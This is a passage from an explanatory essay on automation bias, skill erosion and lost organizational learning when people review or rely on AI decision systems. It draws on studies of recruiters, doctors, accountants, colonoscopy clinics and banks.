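Bainbridge argued that people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, an economist at Harvard Business School, gives a different explanation: people stop checking because it no longer seems worth the effort. In the model in his working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, from about 2022, a reviewer can either accept the machine's answer or spend effort *C* to work out the right one. The reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than *C*.

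Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer checks every case and the two together make no mistakes, because checking always succeeds in this model. If engineers improve the machine until it is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer checks nothing, so 5% of decisions are wrong and the better machine has led to worse decisions. (In the full model, the machine's confidence varies from case to case, and the reviewer checks only the doubtful ones.) The reviewer's choice may be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the patient, who suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

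Experience on the job would also make reviewers more likely to miss mistakes. If a system is wrong in one case in 200 and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors, the reviewer finds only about one error in every 500 cases. In the rest, the reviewer finds nothing or wrongly overrides the system.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer about who deserved an interview. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was.

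Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the weaker (75%) AI about 30, and those with the better (85%) AI about 19. The better AI's users therefore spent about as long as people with no AI, while the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual.

The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters made the right choice in 72.3% of cases without AI. Collins (2024) estimates in *Human-AI collaboration* that they did so in 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found an advantage for the weaker AI on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. One group also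 read that their AI had performed "very well" and the other that theirs had performed "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy figures.

Collins also notes that recruiters using the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted its advice, but they followed it in only about 74% of cases. Even these supposedly inattentive reviewers overrode the AI too often, and in the wrong cases. The experiment is decent evidence that people try less hard when they believe a system is better, but it doesn't give employers a good reason to buy a worse one.

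### No independent information

A reviewer who has only the information the system used has little to check its answer against. The system can also influence the evidence that the reviewer collects afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed this in two online experiments with people who said they were doctors.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because, with either label, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they did not.

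The doctors treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others, a difference of 0.91 standard deviations, which is large by convention. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second (a difference of 0.70 standard deviations). The correct answer for both was 50.

The doctors' own treatment choices had made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average doctor left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

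In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was zero. The labels explain the gap between the two ratings but may not explain the general belief that the drug worked. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment had a group without labels.

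Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable when the disease was unfamiliar and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. This is a fair defense of the treatment decisions, but it is weaker for the ratings, which the doctors gave after watching 60 outcomes. The same thing could happen in an insurance office if adjusters investigated only the claims that software flags. Nearly all the fraud they found would be among flagged claims, and they would conclude that the software is good at detecting fraud.

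### No time

Reviewers may also have no opportunity to look at the case records. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, examined a system called PXDX that the US health insurer Cigna used to reject claims. It reported that an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. This was rule-based software, not machine learning. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

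Internal documents that ProPublica obtained showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

According to The Hospitalist, Cigna said it used the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster, and called a lawsuit over the practice "highly questionable". The figures show that the doctors could not have been exercising medical judgment on individual cases, so both *h* and *f* must have been close to zero and the review could change almost nothing. The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay such a bill rather than appeal, in which case wrong denials would seldom come to light. The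 section on the law discusses whether a signature like this legally counts as human review.

Milder time pressure probably does harm too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial in which Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues warned that the time pressure many clinicians work under is likely to compound errors from automation bias. The physicians in Qazi's trial had more than twelve minutes per case, and those in the heart-sound study could replay a recording as often as they liked. Reviewers may therefore do worse on a busy ward than they did in either experiment.

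### No freedom to disagree

In these experiments, people could override the system without having to justify themselves to a manager or risk being sued, so lack of authority can't explain the errors they missed. The experiments didn't measure how many more errors reviewers would miss if overriding the system had those consequences.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who overrule AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who is unsure has a reason to go along with the software whether or not it is right. Professional training can add to the pressure. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to follow established protocols and to challenge them only for a strong reason. They consider this sensible in most contexts, because the people who write protocols usually have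 more information than any one doctor.

Small features of a workplace might have a similar effect. Suppose a nurse can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph and phone a supervisor to reject it. The nurse has formal authority to override, but on a busy shift will probably use it only for glaring errors. This extra work could even be useful with a very accurate system, since it would prevent some bad overrides, but it would lower *h* along with *f*.

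### Judging first and asking for explanations

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's does not always reduce automation bias. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help in the heart-sound study, but over all four blocks, physicians who judged first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who judged first were less accurate, at 52% against 65%.

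That last difference is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the block had only ten recordings. But the physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate as before while their final answers got worse, which suggests that an independent opinion is of limited use if the reviewer then abandons it.

A hospital that recorded reviewers' first answers could still use them. In the heart-sound study, those answers would have disagreed with the AI's more and more often as it failed, so someone comparing the two sets could have seen the problem even though most of the physicians did not. Judging first may also help people keep their skills, though it slows their work. For this purpose, it matters that reviewers form their own opinions and do not learn to guess what the machine will say.

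Explanations have done little to protect reviewers from bad advice. In the study that AuntMinnieEurope reported, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation comes from the same system as the error, but it may help a reviewer who can check it against another source.

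### Warnings and nudges

Telling reviewers how reliable the system is, and particularly which answers to doubt, has produced better results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light color. Each score was an average from three language models of different families.

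Physicians who received these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest success among the remedies here, although the true effect could be quite small. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

The traffic light is the more interesting of the two because, besides reminding physicians to be careful, it directs their attention to particular cases and gives them independent information they otherwise lack, a second opinion from outside the system. Its value depends on whether the other models recognize the error. Another model may fairly easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer, but a mistake that language models tend to share would get a green light and might become even more persuasive. Shi and colleagues had little success using confidence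 scores to choose between people and AI on hard questions, which is another reason to test such a score on the system's real errors before relying on it.

General warnings are easier to provide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 university students classified fictitious tissue samples. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The researchers concluded that warning people about errors made them less likely to take on the AI's bias. The students were not clinicians, and a warning that applies to every case may also lead people to override the AI more often when it is right. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about how vendors' accuracy figures are presented to reviewers. The physicians in the heart-sound study had been told that their AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker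 and colleagues think this may have led them to trust it too much.

There is less evidence on training than its popularity suggests. In Qazi's first trial, physicians were misled by planted errors even after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. The training was also general. Practice on a particular system's typical mistakes, with the right answer given after each case, might work better. That would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies with feedback.

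### Planting known errors

An organization can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis treatment, recommends training clinicians with simulations that include intentionally wrong AI advice, but does not test them. The trials of Dratsch and Qazi show that planted errors can measure automation bias, but not that planting errors at work makes reviewers more watchful.

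An insurer can estimate *h*, the share of the system's errors that a reviewer overrides, by planting a small number of errors. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 claims a day, and the insurer replaces the system's correct recommendation with a wrong one in five of them. After 20 working days the reviewer has seen 100 planted errors. If the reviewer overrode 40, *h* is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. The insurer also has to count how often the reviewer overrides correct recommendations, because a reviewer who expects planted errors can raise *h* just by rejecting more recommendations. Software must then reverse any planted error the reviewer misses, before it affects a customer or patient.

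Dell'Acqua's model gives some reason to think that planting errors would also improve reviewers' attention. If reviewers know that 1% of cases contain a planted error, and that missing one counts against them, they have more reason to check than when the only errors were the system's own rare ones. This effect would have to be tested, and it might not last once reviewers learned to recognize the planted errors. Planting obvious errors would also overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. A reviewer might catch nine out of ten claims with an absurd payment and still miss most of the system's real mistakes, so the most informative errors to plant are ones the system has made before.

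## What happens to workers' skills when a system does the work?

Planting known errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches this month. The same reviewer may catch fewer in five years because of skill erosion, which Bainbridge expected among plant operators. Skill erosion also includes never acquiring a skill because a system does the task. Researchers have looked for it in an accounting firm, an online experiment and several colonoscopy clinics, and have not always found it.

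### Accountants who no longer knew the steps

The most detailed office case is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm kept other companies' books, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars.

Fixed assets are awkward because a company may write off the same purchase at different speeds in its accounts and on its tax return. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it spreads the cost over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but on its tax return it deducts €25,000 in the first year. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does, the differences pile up and become hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn this mostly by doing it.

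In 2008 the firm adopted specialist software, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the rest. It produced reports laid out like the official tax form, suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask, and could show users how it had processed the data. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm (the names are pseudonyms), recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

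In 2015 senior managers replaced FAMSyst because they wanted the whole firm on one accounting system. They did not realize how much of the fixed-asset work FAMSyst had been doing. The new system had no functions for that work, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The employee who had been responsible for following the rules and teaching them to the others disliked the decision and soon left.

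Some months later, clients and the tax office asked about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. FAMSyst had always recorded them automatically, and the accountants had not known this was part of the job. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants asked for automatic functions in the new system, but their managers thought accountants should have this knowledge themselves. The accountants relearned the work by opening old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and working backwards from its spreadsheets to its method. They also studied its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By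 mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee works faster, but it also makes it easier to go on sleeping badly, so the person needs more of it. At the accounting firm the burden was slow, complicated work. Accountants could lighten it by becoming good at the work, which takes years of careful practice, or by leaving it to the software, which helped at once. Relying on the software then set off two vicious circles:

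- Among the accountants, reliance led to complacency, the assumption that all was well. Complacent accountants worked less attentively, and their skills weakened. The task became harder to do or even understand without the software, so they relied on it more.
- Among the managers, reliance brought savings in time, and the good results made them complacent too. They saw no reason to enforce training, which weakened the accountants' skills further.

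The researchers divide attentive work into three parts, and the accountants did less of each. Activity awareness means knowing the steps of a task and following them as they happen. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained the software's calculations. Competence maintenance means keeping up with the subject, here tax law that changed every year. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening in training sessions because the software already contained the rules. Output assessment means checking the results. Accountants sent FAMSyst's reports to the tax office without examining them, and when the office had questions, an accountant named Mary pasted in the software's suggested replies.

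People usually discover they have lost a skill when they make mistakes, but FAMSyst prevented the mistakes. Queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. The accountants never had to do the task unaided, so they never failed at it. Their managers saw that the reports were accurate and that the software saved time, and nobody tested the accountants' knowledge. The firm had nominal safeguards, including an employee responsible for training and the software's explanations, but it only encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses. The explanations may even have worsened the loss of skill, because people felt they could always look something up later.

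The study covers one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the skill loss themselves. The researchers arrived after the loss had happened and never measured anyone's skill. They inferred the circles from interviews, and although other accountants found the model convincing, nobody has tested whether complacency caused the loss. Amy and Mary had also joined the department at about the time FAMSyst arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points that Sue had, so part of what the firm called lost skill was skill they had never had.

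### From written rules to machine learning

FAMSyst largely applied rules that people had written down. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, class it as an expert system, which is software that reproduces experts' explicit knowledge. A machine-learning model instead learns patterns from past cases, and often nobody can state those patterns as rules.

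The two circles should carry over to machine learning, since they depend on the software being reliable and not on how it works. Recovering lost skills would probably be harder. The accountants could reconstruct FAMSyst's method from its spreadsheets and manual, but a radiologist can't learn to read X-rays by studying a model's parameters. Machine-learning systems are also more likely to need replacing at short notice because of drift, a change in the cases or their surroundings that makes a trained model less accurate. Bauer and colleagues point out that people must then make the decisions themselves until there are enough new cases to retrain the model. But experts sometimes refuse to rely on a system that gives no reasons for its outputs, which would protect their skills.

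Bauer and colleagues tested what happens when people lose access to a machine-learning system, in an online experiment with 291 people in Britain. Participants repeatedly chose between a risky and a safe investment. Four "experts" gave opinions on the state of the market, and participants could earn more by working out which experts to believe under which conditions. They learned the right answer after every choice. For the first 30 choices, about half of the participants also saw predictions from a model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then withdrew the model without warning, and everyone made 30 more choices.

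| | Correct choices, first half | Correct choices, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The model helped people a great deal while they had it, but after it was removed they did 3.2 percentage points worse than the group that had worked without it. They had still learned something, since they were right 61.3% of the time in their first five choices without the model, compared with 55.6% for the other group's very first five choices. But the other group had reached 66.1% by the time the model was removed, so the people with the model had learned a little over half as much. The gap shrank with practice and was no longer statistically significant by the end.

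Participants with the model also became less likely to override it when it was wrong, so *h*, as defined earlier, fell even though they were getting regular feedback. The 18 or so people whose first prediction was wrong may be an exception. They overrode the model more often, and after losing it they did about as well as people who had never had it. The group is too small to prove that an early mistake protects learning, but the result gives employers a reason to show new users some of a system's errors at the start.

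The test for the 3.2-point gap treats each person's 30 choices as if they came from 30 different people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The participants also spent about half an hour learning a puzzle. The experiment therefore shows how help can stop beginners from learning, but provides little evidence on whether experts with decades of practice forget their skills.

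### Experienced doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on experts. Four Polish clinics introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, which switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years in practice.

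Before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Detection rates fell for most of the doctors and at all four clinics.

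The clinics did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, and other conditions changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no record of how long they spent examining each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, adds that it isn't clear how the clinics selected the patients, and that adjusting for known differences probably did not correct for others.

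When the doctors used the software in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This makes a change in the patients more plausible, because detection would have fallen both with and without the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the unaided doctors had become worse, and that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas or cancers in the second period, but these were too rare to show which explanation is right.

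Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the period short so that other things had less time to change, and that doctors this experienced would not normally get better or worse within a few months. The second period also had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. In an article that The Hospitalist carried, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In a December 2025 reply to letters, they more cautiously called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

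"Behavior" may be a better word than "skill" here. Doctors with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially since they still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. They might have searched less thoroughly after getting used to software that marked possible polyps with a green box. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when the software was on. Such a habit could form, and presumably disappear, quickly.

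### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this measure did not require a laboratory report. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

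| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software than before it. The study is larger than the Polish one and followed the doctors for longer, so it deserves at least as much weight. It does not rule out some loss, though, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and wear off once the software is gone, which would fit a change of habit.

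Evidence from Japan casts doubt on that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. For three years, doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. Across 4,712 matched patients, their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

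Doctors' skill may change even when their detection rate stays the same. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the software and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura replies in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, which would make them hard to overlook with or without the software. The patients in the two groups probably differed in some way the matching missed. This explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the hospital's reassuring result, which depends on the same matching.

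*Augmentation or erosion*, the review of clinical reasoning mentioned earlier, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Since the studies from Norway and Japan point the other way, a hospital has no good basis for assuming that detection software will make its experienced doctors less skilled, but it has a decent reason to check whether it does.

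### Experts, beginners and unneeded skills

"Deskilling" can mean that an expert gets worse at a task, that a beginner never learns it, or that a skill disappears because nobody needs it any more. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) uses Berzin and Topol's term "never-skilling" for the beginner's case. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn a system's mistakes as if they were correct.

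In principle, the effect on beginners is more worrying. An expert who has grown careless can recover with practice, as Sue's colleagues did with much more effort, but an organization whose beginners never learn will eventually have no experts. The loss would also take years to show, because a hospital whose software reads most of the normal X-rays from now on could still rely on radiologists who had already trained on thousands of them.

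There is little evidence on how large this risk is. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees may never acquire the unaided skill they need to recognize the software's errors, but it found no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. The Norwegian trainees did not get worse, but trainees would normally be expected to improve over the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and last stages. The study had no comparison group that trained without the software, so it can't show whether the software held them back.

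Some tools seem to help beginners learn. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainee surgeons practiced robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds while software showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group in tests without guidance. Orzeszko and colleagues reported in 2025 that trainees who had detection software early in their training later performed better colonoscopies, though that study looked back at existing records.

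The results may differ from those of Bauer's experiment because the help left learners with different amounts to do. A trainee who can see the ideal path still has to make the stitch, whereas someone who sees the answer to a puzzle can copy it and ignore the clues. Most decision systems in offices are closer to the puzzle, because they give a person a finished answer to accept or reject.

### When losing a skill is no loss

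People have long given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting, which typing replaced, and changing gears by hand. Maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that a worker could spend learning something more useful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for medicine and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

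An organization can judge whether losing a skill is harmful by asking whether anyone is still accountable for the task and whether anyone will have to do it when the system fails. If both answers are no, the loss is harmless. Both answers were yes for the accountants, who were legally responsible for reports they could not have checked and had to take the work back when they lost the software.

Most office workers can't do long division as quickly as their grandparents could, but this doesn't matter because calculators hardly ever fail, another one is always at hand, and nobody expects workers to catch a calculator's mistakes. A radiologist who checks a system's readings, however, needs the skill of reading scans every day, even when the system is working. Without it, *h* falls towards zero and the radiologist signs off on readings without being able to judge them.

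The test requires someone competent to be available soon enough, but not every worker has to keep the skill. The accounting firm found such people at FAMSyst's maker and could have paid for a standing agreement with them. That may be cheaper than training a whole department, though it leaves the firm dependent on its supplier, which can then charge more. Such an agreement works for tax reports that can wait a week, but not for an emergency scan.

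If the only reason to maintain a skill is that an old rule requires a person to sign for the task, it would be better to change who is responsible than to waste effort on the skill. A skill can also matter indirectly, and Bauer and colleagues advise against automating a task if doing it teaches workers how to do related ones.

### Practice without the system

The usual recommendation is that staff regularly work with the system switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues call for this, and for separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. In a letter printed beside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov call for trainees to have periodic sessions without the software and formal tests of competence.

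Regular practice without the system is a sensible way to preserve workers' skills, but the evidence for it is weak. Doctors at the Polish clinics still did 47% of their colonoscopies unaided after the system was introduced. If the decline there was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work, and their skills did not decline. None of these studies compared different amounts of unaided practice, so we cannot tell from them whether one day a month is enough or whether one day a week is too little.

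Working without a good system also leads to worse results. Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for 50 of them. If the software raises detection by about five percentage points, roughly the gain in the veterans' study, then two or three patients a year will go home with adenomas that the doctor would have found with the software on. If the software doesn't help a particular doctor, switching it off won't lead to more missed adenomas.

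Bauer's figures suggest that the harm from lost skill can be smaller than the benefit of the help. The model raised accuracy by 11.5 points while people had it and lowered it by 3.2 points afterwards. If all errors were equally serious, people would have to spend more than three and a half times as long without the model as with it before the help did net harm. If a system is down for one day a month, people spend far less time without it than that. The help could still do net harm if errors on that day are far more serious than usual, or if the lost skill also stops reviewers from catching the system's errors on the other days.

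Simulation avoids the risk to patients and customers, and it lets people practice handling rare failures that they might not meet in years of ordinary work. But someone has to build the exercises, and staff have to leave their normal work to do them. Simulation also prepares people less well for failures its designers did not anticipate.

An organization can have beginners practice on real cases. A trainee radiologist might read 20 films a day without seeing the system's answers, including ordinary films as well as the difficult ones that the system defers. Patients would still get the system's readings (or a senior radiologist's), so their care wouldn't suffer. At two minutes a film, this takes 40 minutes a day, plus a supervisor's time. The trainee should check the readings against something more reliable than the system's answer, such as a later CT scan or a biopsy, to avoid learning the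 system's mistakes. This seems promising, but none of the studies here tested it.

Whichever remedy an organization chooses, it needs to measure unaided skill before the system arrives and at intervals afterward. The accounting firm had training and explanations but no tests, and it learned from the tax office what its staff didn't know. Results from ordinary work are often too noisy to measure skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrives and 800 after, which could take years. Testing the doctor on recorded cases with known answers would reveal a large decline much sooner, but it would show only whether the doctor recognizes a polyp, not whether the doctor steers the camera to it.

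## What does an organization stop learning when it automates its decisions?

An organization can lose knowledge even if none of its workers loses skill. Suppose a bank has ten loan officers with different habits, and one of them sometimes lends to seasonal workers, who earn most of their income in a few months of the year. If these borrowers repay and the bank compares its officers' results, the other nine can copy the practice. If they default, the bank loses money on a few loans but learns something from them. A model that replaces all ten officers applies one policy to every applicant. It may well decide better than the average officer when the bank installs it, but the bank no longer tries other policies.

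### The argument for a loss

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, make the general case in four steps:

1. People who do the same job act in different ways. They can also think about what the organization is trying to achieve and whether an action serves that aim.
2. A machine-learning model relies on statistical analysis of past data. In a plain summary of the research, Balasubramanian, in *AI and Machine Learning*, describes the question such a model answers as "Given x, what is the most likely y?" Somebody has to choose *y* in advance.
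3. When a model replaces people, the organization uses fewer different routines, meaning regular ways of doing a job. It also knows less about why a routine works, where it works and what it implies for other tasks.
4. Organizations learn from this variety and knowledge. With less of both, their learning becomes more myopic, which means that they concentrate on the here and now and overlook better alternatives that are less familiar.

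In Balasubramanian's example, a firm receives 100 applications for a job. A model can pick the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern of past hires. A human recruiter can make the same mistake. But several recruiters probably won't all make it in the same way, so the firm occasionally hires somebody unusual and sees how they do.

The argument is theoretical, and its first two premises hold only partly. Differences between people can be noise, as when one loan officer is tired and another is not, and a bank that never compares its officers' results learns nothing from those differences. The second premise fits a model that engineers train once on old decisions, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because such a system tries different actions and learns from the results. Balasubramanian also notes that the research did not consider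 generative AI.

Balasubramanian and colleagues accept that some circumstances reduce the loss of learning and others increase it. Their premises suggest that the loss should be small when little changes from year to year, because there is less to discover, or when the organization finds out the right answer whatever it decides. A firm that forecasts electricity demand sees the actual demand the next day, even if its forecast was badly wrong. A bank never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it could lose more, especially if it adopts the model in every branch at once.

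The loss could be even larger if rival banks use similar models, because a bank could then no longer learn by watching its competitors. *Making Choices Rational* cites Endacott and Leonardi's term "algorithmic isomorphism" for the danger that machine learning on large pools of shared data makes organizations more alike.

### Simulated organizations

A year earlier, *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues) reached a more hopeful conclusion by simulating organizations on a computer. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023) explains that the simulation extended a model James March published in 1991.

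March's model represents the world as a list of yes-or-no facts. Each simulated employee has a belief, or no opinion, about each fact, and the organization has its own official beliefs. In every round, employees adopt some of the official beliefs, and the organization revises its official beliefs to match those of the employees who know more than it does. If employees adopt official beliefs quickly, they soon all agree, and any mistake they share becomes permanent because nobody is left to contradict it. If they adopt them slowly, their beliefs differ for longer and the organization ends up knowing more. Slow learning counts as exploration and quick learning as exploitation.

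Sturm and colleagues added machine learners to this model. People give the machines initial knowledge, the machines then learn on their own, and the organization adds their findings to its official beliefs. The researchers varied how quickly people adopted official beliefs, how well the machines learned at the outset, how intensively people readjusted the machines, and how often the facts changed.

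Machines that learned well from the start reduced the need for human exploration. They supplied new beliefs, so the organization could let its employees agree quickly and still keep learning. When the machines learned poorly, the organization still depended on people to explore.

Human adjustment of the machines mostly helped, but too much of it could be harmful. The model's structure suggests that this is because adjusting a machine brings it closer to what people currently believe. That is useful if people have learned something the machine has not. But if they already agree on something false, the adjustment overrides the only learner that might have reached a different conclusion. When the facts kept changing, relying on the machines' knowledge could help the organization keep up, but only with heavy investment in setting up the machines and coordinating them with people.

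These results don't refute Balasubramanian and colleagues. The researchers choose a number for the machine's ability to learn in the simulation, whereas in a real bank that ability depends on whether the model gets any data about the kinds of people it refuses. The list of facts is also fixed, so no simulated employee can discover that it leaves out something important, or decide that the organization is pursuing the wrong aim. Balasubramanian and colleagues fear losing these human contributions, and a simulation that omits them can't measure their value.

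The practical advice also changes with the details of the simulation. In a 2023 follow-up, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues found that organizations did best when people and machines influenced each other's learning equally. A year later, in *Organizational Learning and Enactment*, they found that the best arrangement depended largely on how the people learned.

### Traders who learned from a machine

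*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) describes how traders and a reinforcement-learning system learned from each other at the investment firm Allianz Global Investors. The traders bought and sold futures contracts, and for each order they chose one of more than 190 ready-made trading programs to carry it out. The firm built the system to make the same choice. The system learned from its own trades and from the humans' trades, and from February 19, 2021 the traders could see its advice.

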